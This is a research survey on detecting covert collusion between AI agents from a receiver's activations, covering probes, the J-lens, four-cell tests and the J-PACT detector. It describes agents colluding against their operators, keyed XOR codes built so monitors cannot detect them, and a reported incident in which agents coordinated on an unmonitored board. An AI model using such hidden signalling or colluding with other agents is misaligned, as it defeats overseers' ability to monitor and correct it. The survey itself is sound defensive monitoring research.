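# Detecting from a receiving model's activations that it has recognised a collusion signal

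## What it means for a model to recognise a signal, and how to test for it

AI agents are programs, built around a large language model, that send messages, call tools and make decisions with little supervision. When several agents share a task, some may work together toward a goal their operator never approved and hide it from anyone monitoring them. Researchers call this secret collusion. The standard illustration is the prisoners' problem, posed by Gustavus Simmons in 1984, in which two prisoners must plan an escape through letters that a warden reads. They can do so using steganography, which hides one message inside another that looks ordinary. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) relate collusion between language models to this problem and warn that it may limit what a monitor can learn from transcripts.

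Unlike the warden, an overseer who runs an AI agent's model can record its activations while it reads a message. An agent that acts on an instruction hidden in a harmless-looking remark must somehow detect that instruction, and this may leave a trace in its activations. It is fairly easy to find some internal difference between colluding and honest agents, but much harder to show that the difference is related to the signal.

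Agents can coordinate without a code. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that in July 2026 roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents, which OpenAI had intended to isolate from one another, coordinated on an unsanctioned message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. The board was unmonitored, and the messages quoted in the report are in clipped but readable English, not code.

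### A one-bit code

The sender is the agent that emits a covert signal, and the receiver is the agent that reads it and may act on it. The cue is whatever the receiver has to pick out of its input. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, built a nearly minimal case. Sellers in a simulated market post short public remarks, and two of them have privately agreed that a remark from the sender starting with S means "hold your asking price" and one starting with L means "lower it". Every remark has an S version and an L version with the same ordinary meaning, and a random schedule picks between them. To the other sellers, the remarks look like small talk about the market.

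An outsider who suspected first letters could still break this code by comparing the letters with the prices that follow. A shared random bit prevents that. Let S be the secret bit (0 for hold, 1 for lower) and let K be the result of a fair coin toss that both agents know in advance. The sender transmits

$$M = S \oplus K,$$

where ⊕ is XOR, the operation that gives 0 when two bits agree and 1 when they differ. Suppose the sender wants a lower price, so S = 1, and the coin gave K = 1. Then M = 0. The informed reader, who has K, computes 0 ⊕ 1 = 1 and lowers its price. An uninformed reader sees M = 0 and faces two equally good stories, S = 0 with K = 0 or S = 1 with K = 1, so its odds on S stay exactly where they were.

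Mutual information, written I(X;Y), measures this in bits as the amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. Here I(S;M) = 0, but for a reader who already has K, the message gives one bit of information about S if both values of S are equally likely. The agents need a fresh K for each message. If they reuse one, an outsider can XOR the two messages to cancel K and learn whether the two secrets were equal.

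XOR hides the value of the bit, but the coded messages must also look like innocent ones to hide that a code exists. Denamganaï gives a bound for this: if the two kinds of message differ by at most ε in relative entropy (a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are), then the chance that a monitor scores a random coded message above a random innocent one is at most ½ + √(ε/2). This limit is 0.6 when ε = 0.02 and ½, no better than chance, when ε = 0. An ε of 0 is realistic because perfectly secure schemes exist for language models when two parties share a key. In the simulated market, a language model that read only the sender's remarks detected no collusion in any of 50 markets, and when it read every seller's remarks, it flagged 9 of the 10 markets where nobody colluded.

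### Why the receiver must hold the information

*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that hidden content is useful only if it changes what the receiver does, so an auditor can look for it in the receiver's decisions. The argument for also examining the receiver's activations is that they produce those decisions.

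A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes on the way are its activations; call all of them together H. When the receiver chooses an action A, it draws the action from probabilities that it computed from H. The secret can then reach the action only through the activations, and the data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, gives

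$$I(A;S) \le I(H;S).$$

If the action depends on S, the activations hold at least as much information about S as the action does.

Denamganaï recorded only behaviour, but that is enough to calculate the bound. In a calibration run, the receiver followed the letter in 35 of 36 hours of trading. If the two letters are equally common and the errors fall evenly on both, an action that agrees with the letter 97% of the time carries about 0.8 bits of information about the letter, so the activations must have held at least that much. In another version of the market, the sender also stated an intention in plain words, which contradicted the letter about half the time. The receiver then followed the letter in 59 of 90 hours, and the same calculation gives 0.07 bits. This is only a lower bound, because a receiver that read the code perfectly but mostly ignored it would produce the same low figure.

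The inequality is close to trivial, and it guarantees less than it seems to. If a receiver has both the key K and the message M in its input, its activations already contain K and M at the first layer, and together these determine S. So I(H;S) is one bit before the model has combined the two, and it would still be one bit if the model never recognised the code.

Anwar and colleagues distinguish information that is present from information that a given class of decoders can use. Encrypting a text need not remove any information in Shannon's sense, but it can make the text useless to any reader with limited computing power. The detectors in most of this research are linear, meaning that they can only draw a flat boundary through the space of activations. If the four combinations of M and K are the corners of a square, S = 0 occupies one diagonal and S = 1 the other, and no straight line separates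 the two. A linear detector at the first layer therefore does no better than chance. It can succeed only once a later layer has computed the XOR and stored the answer in a form that a flat boundary can split. A more powerful classifier could compute the XOR itself, so its success would be weak evidence that the receiver had done so. This is a reason to prefer a linear detector, although its failure proves little, because the receiver may hold the decoded bit in some other form.

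The monitor also needs activations from when the receiver decodes the signal. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) assumes "white-box" access, in which the monitor can read each agent's activations while the agent writes its public message, but cannot see the agent's private instructions or private channel. But the receiver might decode the signal at another time, such as while it reads the sender's remark. It might also pass the remark to a script that decodes it and sets the price, in which case the secret would affect the price without passing through the model. If a company offers a model only through an online interface, nobody outside the company can read the model's activations.

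### Probes, scores and steering

Inside the model, each token position has a running vector that every layer reads and adds to, the residual stream. Molinari and Bettineschi (2026), in *Multi-Agent Collusion and the J-Space*, write $h_\ell(t)$ for this vector at layer ℓ and position t. A probe is a small classifier that takes such a vector as its input. The simplest and most common kind, the linear probe, computes

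$$s = w \cdot h_\ell(t) + b,$$

which means multiplying each entry of the vector by a matching weight in w, adding up the products, and adding a constant b. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and the score says how far the activations lie along it. To find w, a researcher collects activations from two labelled groups of examples and fits the weights that best tell the groups apart; a cruder method subtracts the average vector of one group from that of the other. Either way the probe picks up whatever distinguishes the two groups, including things the researcher did not have in mind.

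The usual grade for a probe is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s^{+} > s^{-}),$$

with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.0. A monitor in use, however, needs a threshold above which it raises an alarm, and so a second number matters: recall at a fixed false-alarm rate. Recall at 1% false alarms is the share of positives above a threshold that only one negative in a hundred exceeds. Even 1% is generous, since a monitor that checks 100,000 innocent messages a day at that rate raises 1,000 false alarms a day.

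A probe can have a high AUROC and still catch few or none of the positives at a low false alarm rate. For example, a probe could score one negative in fifty above every positive and all the other negatives below every positive. Its AUROC would be 0.98, but at 1% false alarms the threshold would sit among those few high-scoring negatives, above all the positives, and recall would be zero. Real probes show the same problem less severely. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by agents that use tools, reports a falsification probe with an AUROC of 0.979 that catches 56.8% of the positives at 2% false alarms and 18.9% at 1%. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor that combined activations with observable features reached an AUROC of 0.957 but caught 64% of the positives at a threshold certified for 5% false alarms, short of the study's 80% requirement.

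A high score shows only that a direction in the activations goes along with the label. Whether the model uses that direction is a matter for steering, in which the researcher changes the activations and watches the behaviour. One can add a multiple of a direction v,

$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

or remove the part of h that lies along v, or exchange the amounts that lie along two directions. Molinari and Bettineschi do the last of these inside a receiver and repeat it with random pairs of directions. The repeat is necessary because a large enough push in almost any direction disturbs a model. Steering has a gap of its own, too. A direction that stands for "lower the price" will lower the price when someone adds it, whether or not the receiver ever read a code.

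### Exposure, recognition and decision

A single probe score tends not to distinguish between a receiver's exposure to a cue, its recognition of the cue, and its decision to act on it. Exposure means that the cue, or the instruction that explains it, is in the receiver's context. Recognition means that the model registers the cue internally as meaningful. Decision means that the model chooses to act on the cue. The seller in Denamganaï's market is exposed as soon as its prompt explains the letters. It recognises the cue when a remark beginning with L changes its internal representation of "lower", and it decides when it settles on a price.

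Behaviour does not always show whether the receiver missed a signal or recognised it and did not act on it. In 44 of the hours when the sender also stated an intention, the statement conflicted with the letter, and the receiver followed the letter in 25. In the other 19, it may have missed the letter, or it may have read it and followed the statement instead. The recorded prices are the same in both cases, but a good internal measurement would distinguish them.

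Such a measurement can mistake exposure for recognition. If every colluding agent has a long secret instruction in its prompt and no honest agent does, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the instruction. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) may be an example of this problem. On four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models, its deception probes passed an AUROC of 0.98 within the first 15 to 20% of the layers. That is suspiciously early for a model to have worked out that it is going to deceive, and the paper raises the concern that the probes respond to the system prompt, the standing instructions at the top of the context. It therefore excludes the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one. This probably gives only limited protection, because the residual stream carries information about the prompt into the later layers, where the AUROC stays above 0.996.

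Mohsin and Rahman distinguish between an agent receiving a collusive instruction, holding a collusive goal and deciding to act on that goal. Their rule is that a probe's AUROC supports a claim about one of these only if the two groups of agents being compared differ only in that one and in what they write as a result. One way to arrange such a comparison is to include agents that receive the collusive instruction and refuse it. Their scheme has no variable for recognising a partner's coded remark, and testing for that requires a comparison that varies the remark as well as the agent reading it.

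### A test with four cells

No paper named above proposes the following test in this form; it is an inference from the definitions. Take two readers that run the same model on the same task, and give the code to only one of them. Show each reader a message with the cue and a message without it, the two messages being as alike in meaning as possible. Then average the probe's score in each of the four cells. With invented numbers:

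| | Cue present | Cue absent |
|---|---|---|
| Informed reader | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Uninformed reader | 0.7 | 0.5 |

A study that compared only the two readers of the coded message would find 2.4 against 0.7, a gap of 1.7, and might report that it had detected recognition. But the informed reader scores 2.0 with no cue in sight. Most of the gap comes from knowing the code, which is exposure. The cue raises the informed reader's score by 0.4, and half of this is not special either, because the cue also raises the score of the uninformed reader by 0.2, perhaps since remarks with the cue are slightly odd as English. What is left is the interaction:

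$$(2.4 - 2.0) - (0.7 - 0.5) = 0.2.$$

Of the figures in the table, recognition could explain only this 0.2. The figure needs an error bar because whether 0.2 is large depends on how much scores vary between messages.

The scale for measuring the interaction also needs to be fixed before anyone sees the data, and the raw score is the sensible choice. Many probes use the logistic function to turn their score into a probability between 0 and 1, which compresses differences near the ends of the range. Applying that function to the four averages above changes the interaction from +0.2 to about −0.01, because the informed reader's probability is already so close to 1 that the cue can raise it only slightly. An effect that changes sign with the scale is not convincing evidence.

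The XOR code fits the test unusually well. If the bits are written as +1 and −1 instead of 0 and 1, XOR becomes multiplication, so the secret is the product of the message and the key. Neither the message nor the key affects the secret when averaged over the other, so only their combination matters, which is what an interaction measures. An experimenter can run all four combinations of message and key and check whether the output of a probe for the secret varies with the product. A probe that responds only to the key's presence in the prompt, or only to the wording of the remark, scores zero on this comparison.

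Even a clean result has two weaknesses. First, an agent that knows some code exists may examine every remark more closely, so any odd wording could raise its score more than an outsider's. Adding a third reader that has learned a different code, one the remark does not use, would control for this, but the experiment would then need more than four cells. Second, the interaction does not separate recognising the cue from deciding to act on it, since a receiver that has decided to cut its price differs internally from one that has not. One can address this by taking the activations early, while the receiver is still reading, or by including receivers that understand the cue but do not act on it.

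Related tests already exist for behaviour. Anwar and colleagues compare a Receiver that can decode a message with a Sentinel, a trusted agent of similar ability that cannot. Their steganographic gap is the amount by which the message improves the Receiver's performance on some task, minus the amount by which it improves the Sentinel's:

$$\Delta_{\text{steg}} = \left[U_{\text{rec}}(\text{with}) - U_{\text{rec}}(\text{without})\right] - \left[U_{\text{sen}}(\text{with}) - U_{\text{sen}}(\text{without})\right].$$

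This is structured like the four-cell test, but with task performance U in place of a probe score. In one experiment, models learned to track a series of coin flips in codewords such as "Sun" for heads and "Moon" for tails. A Sentinel that had not learned the codewords gained almost nothing from the reasoning, with a gap of 0.92 on a scale where 1 means that it gains nothing. However, the same model wrote and used the text, so the result concerns a model communicating with itself, not a pair of agents.

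Denamganaï's test comes closer to collusion between two agents. It replays the receiver's logged prompts with the sender's last remark reworded, which destroys the first-letter code but keeps the meaning. It then measures how far the receiver's distribution of actions moves, on a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap), and subtracts the same measurement for an outsider in the receiver's place. The difference was 0.59 with the code and about −0.01 when the two sellers shared a bonus but no code. In the original run, the outsider's actions did not shift beyond the noise, so the whole effect came from the partner. The evidence is good but covers only one market, one model, a scripted sender and a code that rewording is certain to break. The test would miss a code carried by the choice of topic, because that code would survive the rewording. It also measures only actions, so a receiver that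 recognised the letter and ignored it would score zero, though its activations could still show the recognition.

Experiments on activations have used three kinds of cue, and the informed and uninformed readers differ in each. The first is a partner's coded message, as in card counting, where a player who knows the code reads the table talk. The two readers can be the same model with different prompts, so the four-cell test applies directly. The second is text that the model itself wrote earlier, which it may be able to tell from text by others. A prompt can't make a model the author of a text, so the natural uninformed reader is a different model, and a direction found in one model's activations has no fixed counterpart in another's. The third is a trigger, a specific input that training has linked to a hidden behaviour; the link is called a backdoor. The uninformed reader is the same model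 without the backdoor training. That training changes the weights, so a difference between the two readers may reflect the training in general and have little to do with the trigger. Only the partner's message is a covert signal from one agent to another. The other two cues come from work on single models and offer methods and analogies for studying collusion.

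## Card counting: reading and altering the count inside the receiver

A probe's score can be high merely because the receiver's prompt contains the brief, the private instruction to collude. Molinari and Bettineschi looked inside the receiver for the content of the signal itself. They used the blackjack task from Rose and colleagues' NARCBench benchmark. In this task, a player who counts cards uses table talk to signal whether the count is negative, neutral or hot, and a partner who knows the code bets accordingly. If the receiver has decoded the signal, its activations should differ between a negative hand and a hot one, even though its brief is the same in both.

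### The Jacobian lens

The last layer of a language model is the easiest to read, because there the model multiplies the residual stream by a fixed unembedding matrix, $W_U$, in which each row gives one vocabulary token's score as the next word. An older method, the logit lens, applies the same matrix to the middle layers. This often produces gibberish, because a middle layer may not store information in the coordinates that the last layer uses. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which translates the middle layer's coordinates into the last layer's before applying $W_U$.

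The translation comes from asking what a small nudge does. If one entry of the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t changes slightly, the last layer changes too, at position t and at every later position t′. The Jacobian is the table of these effects: each cell gives the change in one entry of the last layer per unit change in one entry of layer ℓ. On a single prompt, the table mixes the model's general tendency to put a concept into words with whatever it happens to be doing with the concept there. To isolate the tendency, Gurnee and colleagues averaged over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble training text:

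$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final}}(t')}{\partial h_\ell(t)}\right], \qquad t' \ge t.$$

This gives one matrix per layer. Multiplying an activation by $J_\ell$ and then by $W_U$, with the model's usual rescaling (norm) in between, gives every token a score:

$$\text{scores} = W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell(t)).$$

The highest-scoring tokens form a short list of words that the activation disposes the model to say, now or later.

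Suppose the residual stream has only two entries. In the last layer the first stands for "cold" and the second for "hot", but a middle layer stores them the other way round, so $J_\ell$ swaps them. The logit lens decodes a middle-layer activation of (3, 1) as "cold". The J-lens first applies $J_\ell$, which gives (1, 3), and so decodes it as "hot". Each token c has its own direction in the middle layer, $v_{\ell,c} = J_\ell^\top W_U[c]$, and before rescaling, the token's score is the dot product of the activation with that direction. Every word in the vocabulary therefore has something like a linear probe that doesn't have to be fitted to labelled examples of collusion.

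One of Gurnee and colleagues' test prompts was "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appeared in the middle-layer readout of Claude Sonnet 4.5, though neither the prompt nor the answer contains it. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" inside the model, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-step questions like this, these swaps produced the correct new answer in 70% of trials with that model.

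A word can also appear in the readout without affecting what the model does. When Sonnet read a passage in Spanish, the lens showed "Spanish" whether the task was to name the language or to continue the text. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the language the model named, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. A study of a receiver therefore needs to swap words as well as read them out.

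The lens's reliability on other models is unsettled. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper* (2026), written at Anthropic's invitation, describes a successful replication on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, but the reviewer rates the lens as better at suggesting hypotheses than at confirming them. A reader's comment on the review reports a pre-registered test on Qwen2.5-7B, in which the lens scored 0.746 at detecting that a model had silently followed a hint. Simple word statistics scored 0.690, and the difference was smaller than the margin set in advance. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that, on this small model from 2019, the J-lens was worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers on one of its measures.

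### Reading the count

Molinari and Bettineschi had DeepSeek-V4-Flash, an open-weight model with 284 billion parameters, play every seat at the table. They took the J-lens's top ten words at each of layers 19 to 38, where the readout is meaningful but does not yet predict the next word. They count a receiver as holding a word if the word appears in any of these twenty lists. This rule is lenient, since up to 200 words can qualify at a single position.

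For each count range, they chose a set of words as its signature. The signature for a negative count includes "negative", "cold" and "low". At the last token of the sender's message, the true range's signature appeared in the receiver's activations on 41% of negative hands, 54% of neutral hands and 62% of hot hands. In every range, the true signature appeared more often than either of the others. When they gave the same player the honest agents' instructions with the same table and message, each signature appeared on at most 10% of the hands in any range.

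The gap between the two players is weak evidence on its own, because the honest player lacks the entire private agreement, not just the key to the code. A brief about card counting could fill a model's activations with words about the count. Gurnee and colleagues found that merely mentioning a concept can bring it into the readout almost as strongly as an instruction to concentrate on it. But the colluding receiver has its brief on every hand, so the brief cannot explain why its readout favours "cold" on some hands and "high" on others. Something that varies with the hand must cause that difference, and the sender's remark is the obvious candidate. In terms of the four-cell test, the informed reader's score moves with the cue, while the uninformed reader's can move by at most 0.10.

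However, Molinari and Bettineschi chose the signatures from words over-represented in this same receiver's readouts for each range. For example, a word qualified as neutral only if it appeared in the readouts at least 1.8 times as often on neutral hands as on hands of either other range. This selection guarantees some of the match between signature and count, and only a test on fresh hands would show how much. The hot signature also includes "nonsense", "atypical" and "misguided", which may describe the sender's way of talking better than a count.

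Tone could also explain why the receiver held words such as "positive" and "high". In the one code that the paper illustrates, the pair had agreed that upbeat remarks would mean hot, so a receiver that attended closely to the mood at the table could hold those words without decoding anything. The honest player rarely held such words after reading the same remarks, but its instructions gave it no reason to attend to the remarks. Testing a pair that had agreed on the reverse code, with cheerful remarks for a negative count, would settle the matter, because tone could not explain why a receiver held "cold" after a cheerful remark.

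In the same illustration, on two hot hands from one shoe (the stack of cards from which a series of hands is dealt), the colluding receiver's list at layer 25, just before its reply, contained "decode" in several forms and languages. The honest player's list did not. This is the most striking readout in the study, but it may not mark the moment of recognition. "Decode" names an activity, not a count, and if a receiver has a code to apply, the word may appear in its list after every remark. Testing this would require remarks that carry no signal, which this task lacks because even "neutral" is a signal.

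The readout also often misses a count that the receiver can report. When Molinari and Bettineschi prompted the receiver for the count, it gave the right range on 92% of negative hands, more than twice the share on which its readout had held the negative signature. Perhaps the receiver represents the count in a form that the lens can't express as a single word, or perhaps it finishes decoding only when it needs the answer. Gurnee and colleagues saw something similar with line lengths. Sonnet broke lines at about the right column with no number words in its readout, and the numbers appeared only when a question required them.

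### Exchanging two coordinates

To test whether the receiver uses these directions, Molinari and Bettineschi exchanged "Negative" and "HOT" inside it. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the J-lens directions of these tokens at a given layer. The directions can overlap, so the amount of each in an activation h comes from the pseudoinverse V⁺, which finds the two amounts that together fit h best. Let c = V⁺h be these amounts in a run without any edit. The target amounts are

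$$c^* = c + \alpha(\sigma(c) - c),$$

where σ swaps the two entries and α sets the strength. The edit is then

$$h \leftarrow h + V(c^* - V^{+}h).$$

The bracket is the wanted amounts minus the present amounts, so the edit replaces the old amounts with the new and leaves the rest of h unchanged. If an activation contains 3 units of "Negative" and 1 of "HOT", α = 1 swaps them to give 1 and 3, and α = 1.25 overshoots to 0.5 and 3.5. The edit applies at every layer from 19 to 38 so that no layer in that range can use the original amounts.

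The choice of positions matters just as much. A J-lens direction for "HOT" is built to make the model more likely to say "HOT", so adding it at the position where the model produces its answer could make it say "HOT" whatever the count. Molinari and Bettineschi therefore left that position unedited and changed all the earlier ones. They ended the receiver's prompt with "PRIVATE: Running count is", the start of a private note, and took as its answer whichever of "negative", "neutral" and "hot" the model scored highest as the next word. Any change in the answer must then have come from the edits at earlier positions.

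They ran this on 140 hands: 61 negative, 37 neutral and 42 hot. For each group, the table gives the share of hands that the receiver read as negative, neutral or hot. The exchange uses α = 1.25, and the last three rows pool three exchanges of random word pairs at the same α.

| Edit | True range | Read as negative | Read as neutral | Read as hot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Negative | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
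| None | Neutral | 0.24 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| None | Hot | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.81 |
| HOT and Negative | Negative | 0.30 | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| HOT and Negative | Neutral | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| HOT and Negative | Hot | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Random pairs | Negative | 0.92 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Random pairs | Neutral | 0.20 | 0.72 | 0.08 |
| Random pairs | Hot | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.83 |

The receiver read one of 61 negative hands as hot without the edit and about 35 of 61 with it. The exact exchange, at α = 1, had a smaller effect, causing the receiver to read 30% of negative hands as hot.

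The receiver's readout follows the content of the cue, and changing two of the directions in that readout changes the count that the receiver reports. This is stronger evidence of recognition than any gap between an informed and an uninformed reader, because a long brief in the prompt could produce such a gap but neither of these results. The measurement also tests recognition rather than decision, as it should, because it scores the count in a note and not the bet. Nobody knows, however, whether the edited receiver would have bet differently.

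An exchange should also turn hot hands into negative ones, but the receiver read more hot hands as hot than before and none as negative. The formula suggests one explanation, which the paper does not test. The exchange raises the amount of "HOT" only where the amount of "Negative" was larger. If "Negative" was larger on hot hands as well, perhaps because the receiver represents a high count through "positive" or "high" and not through the token "HOT", the edit pushed every hand towards hot. Neutral hands also moved that way, from 0.08 to 0.24, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the experiment is closer to planting an answer than to exchanging a decoded one, and planting an answer might work on a receiver that had never read a code. It is reasonable to ask for a two-way effect, since a model's choice flipped in both directions when Gurnee and colleagues exchanged its "repeat" and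 "switch" strategies between two prompts in a simple choice task.

The receiver may have represented a hot count despite the failure on hot hands. *MicroLens* (2026) examined when exchanges of this kind work in Gemma-3-4B-it, a small open model. The exchanges produced the new answer for 73% and 45% of pairs on two fact-lookup tasks, but for at most 7% on antonyms and translation, where the lens did not show the word at its own position. Pasting in the new word's activation worked 80 to 88% of the time on antonyms and translation, so the information was present in a form that the lens did not capture.

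The random pairs are also a weaker control than they seem, because they were words such as "supplying" and "Forests" that have nothing to do with blackjack. The receiver's activations probably contain little of either word, and exchanging two near-zero amounts changes very little, even at the same α. A fairer control would make random changes of the same size, as *MicroLens* did, or exchange two words that are prominent in the readout but irrelevant to the count. Still, the pattern of answers suggests that the intervention did not simply damage the model. The receiver classified most of the misread negative hands as hot rather than neutral, and its accuracy on the neutral and hot hands rose slightly.

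It is also unclear which part of the receiver's processing the exchange altered. The edit covers the whole prompt except the final position, including the passage that defines the signals, so it could have changed the receiver's representation of the code but not of the remark. Restricting the edit to the tokens of the sender's message would separate these possibilities.

These results come from one model and one benchmark, and hands from the same shoe share a code, so the 140 hands are not independent tests. There is also reason to expect different results elsewhere. Gurnee and colleagues call the part of an activation that a few J-lens directions can reconstruct the J-space, and in Sonnet 4.5 it never accounted for more than 10% of the variance. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a decision that did not depend on the J-space. The model's acceptance rate was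 0.467. It stayed between 0.450 and 0.467 when the experimenters exchanged only the J-space part of the activations, and fell to zero when they exchanged only the remainder. A monitor that used only the J-lens would miss recognition of that sort.

### What a pair shares: J-PACT

Molinari and Bettineschi also used the lens to compare agents with one another. NARCBench's committee tasks have four agents, and in the collusion runs two of them are told to work against the official task. Just before replying, 86 of 100 colluders held a word for misrepresentation, concealment or remorse, compared with 33 of the same agents under honest instructions. Words of remorse, such as "regret" and "apologies", were the most distinctive, appearing in 51 colluders and 3 of the agents under honest instructions. The two colluders shared such a word that neither honest agent held in 35 of 50 collusion runs, while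 at least one pair of agents shared a word that the other two lacked in only 4 of 50 control runs. These words concern the colluders' instructions and the deception ahead, so they are not evidence that an agent recognised a partner's signal. But the overlap led Molinari and Bettineschi to a detector that needs no labelled examples, the Jacobian Pair Contrast (J-PACT).

It starts by approximating each agent's activation as a sum of J-lens directions with nonnegative weights. Let $z_{i,c}$ be the share of agent i's total weight that falls on concept c. For agents i and j, the geometric mean

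$$g_{ij,c} = \sqrt{z_{i,c}\,z_{j,c}}$$

is large only if both give c weight. Agents on the same task share many concepts innocently, so J-PACT subtracts what the two share with everyone else. With N agents,

$$r_{ij,c} = \left[g_{ij,c} - \frac{1}{2(N-2)}\sum_{k \ne i,j}\left(g_{ik,c} + g_{jk,c}\right)\right]_+,$$

where the subscript + means that negative values become zero. Suppose that "signal" takes up 0.09 of agent A's weight, 0.04 of B's and 0.01 each of C's and D's. Then A and B share 0.06. A shares 0.03 with each outsider and B shares 0.02 with each, for an average of 0.025, and the contrast is 0.035. A concept to which all four agents give the same share has a contrast of zero. J-PACT averages the contrast over layers and turns, and then over the concepts that the pair shared more with each other than with the rest at some point. The highest-scoring pair sets the score for the whole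 run.

The AUROCs below are averages over four open-weight models. The supervised probe comes with NARCBench, and the word-list score is the average lens score of 18 words, including "secret", "signal", "decode" and "partner".

| Detector | Committee | Blackjack | Agents with different roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| J-PACT | 0.921 | 0.991 | 0.519 |
| Supervised probe | 0.993 | 0.999 | 0.729 |
| Word list | 0.745 | 1.000 | 0.652 |

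A score of 0.921 on the committee tasks is good for a method without labels. The blackjack score is weaker evidence, because the crude word list separated the two kinds of run perfectly on all four models. Words such as "signal" and "partner" fit any brief to collude by code, so exposure to the brief could explain the whole result. It could also explain the J-PACT result, since only the two colluders have the brief and anything it puts into their activations counts as shared by that pair. For these tests, the models read transcripts released with the benchmark and did not play the hands themselves.

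In the third set of tasks, the agents have different jobs, such as a developer and three reviewers, and J-PACT falls to chance. It assumes that honest agents are interchangeable, but two honest reviewers share much that a developer lacks. J-PACT also has only one round of data from each agent in these tasks, but this probably matters less, since it still reached 0.781 on the committee tasks and 0.879 on blackjack with a single round.

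With four agents, J-PACT cannot reliably tell the colluding pair from the other two agents. For A and B, it subtracts the average sharing between A and C, A and D, B and C, and B and D. For C and D, it subtracts the same average. If the colluders share something that the honest agents lack, and the honest agents share something that the colluders lack, both pairs stand out. When J-PACT flagged a run at a 5% false-alarm rate, its top pair was either the colluding pair or the other pair in 99% of committee runs and 100% of blackjack runs, compared with 33% for guessing. A human investigator would then have to inspect both pairs.

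Larger groups should reduce this ambiguity. Suppose two of N agents collude, and all the honest agents share some concept equally while the colluders lack it. By the formula, an honest pair then keeps only 2/(N − 2) of what it shares on that concept, because the other honest agents share it too. That fraction is 1 when N = 4, 2/3 when N = 5 and 1/4 when N = 10, while the colluding pair keeps everything that only those two agents share. Molinari and Bettineschi tested only groups of four.

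## Llama-3-8B-Instruct telling its own text from other people's

In the card-counting task, the receiver could decode the table talk only because its brief explained the code. Two copies of one model might be able to collude without such an explanation. If a model can tell its own text from others', an ability called self-recognition, a receiver could recognise from a message's style that a copy of itself wrote it, and cooperate with the sender for that reason. An overseer who searched both prompts for a code would find none, because the agents would be relying on their shared weights.

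*Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the danger with two copies of the same lawyer on opposite sides of a dispute. If one copy recognises the other, it can simulate the other's next moves, try to work out the other client's secrets, or secretly go easy on its copy.

Style can reveal who the partner is, but it carries no instruction such as "lower your price". Two copies of a model would have to arrive at the same plan independently, which probably works only for some plans. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026), models that knew they were playing a copy could partly exploit that knowledge in games that reward matching choices, but not in games that require different choices, because identical reasoning tended to lead both players to the same one. Two copies might therefore both keep their prices high but fail to settle which should win an auction.

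No study appears to have tested this cue by recording a receiver's activations while it reads a copy's message and has a chance to collude. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) examined how agents play when the experimenters tell them how similar their partner is to them, so the agents did not have to recognise anyone's writing. In *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024, appeared at ICLR 2025), Ackerman and Panickssery raise the worry that copies might keep information for one another. Their experiments address a simpler question, whether one model can tell that it wrote a text and what happens in its activations when it does.

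### Own text against human text

Llama-3-8B-Instruct is a small open chat model from Meta. Ackerman and Panickssery had it write texts for four datasets that also contain human versions. The human versions are three or four short highlights of a news article in CNN/DailyMail, a one-sentence summary of a BBC article in XSUM, and a response to an instruction about a Wikipedia text in Dolly. For the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), the model continued passages from sources such as Reddit and the EU AI Act, and the human version was the real continuation. Each dataset supplied 1,000 texts or slightly more.

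In the paired test, the model received two texts labelled 1 and 2, together with the article and the writing instructions, and had to pick the one it had written. It received each pair in both orders. It could tell its own text from human text in all four datasets, and from other AI models' text in all but SAD.

Much of this ability came from using length as a clue. The model's summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, for example, were typically 1.5 times as long as the human ones. When Ackerman and Panickssery trimmed all texts to the same length, the model could still tell its own text from a human's, though mostly less often. Its ability to tell its own text from that of other AI models disappeared or became much weaker, except when the other text came from the base model (the version of Llama 3 without chat training), whose output is sometimes degenerate.

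Whether length should count as a confound is debatable, because a tendency to write long summaries is a real part of a model's style, and a receiver could use it to look for a copy of itself.

The single-text test is harder. The model sees one text and answers whether it wrote it, yes or no. Ackerman and Panickssery scored this by comparing the probability of "yes" after the model's own text with the probability after the other author's text:

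$$\text{accuracy} = P\big(p_{\text{yes}}(\text{own}) > p_{\text{yes}}(\text{other})\big).$$

This is close to an AUROC on matched pairs, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the percentages for comparisons with human text. In the last column, the model saw only the text, without the article or instructions.

| Dataset | Chat model | Base model | Chat model, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/DailyMail | 57.2 | 50.0 | 53.2 |
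| XSUM | 61.0 | 50.3 | 40.6 |
| Dolly | 52.3 | 49.5 | 52.2 |
| SAD | 65.8 | 48.5 | 65.6 |
| Quora answers | – | – | 62.3 |

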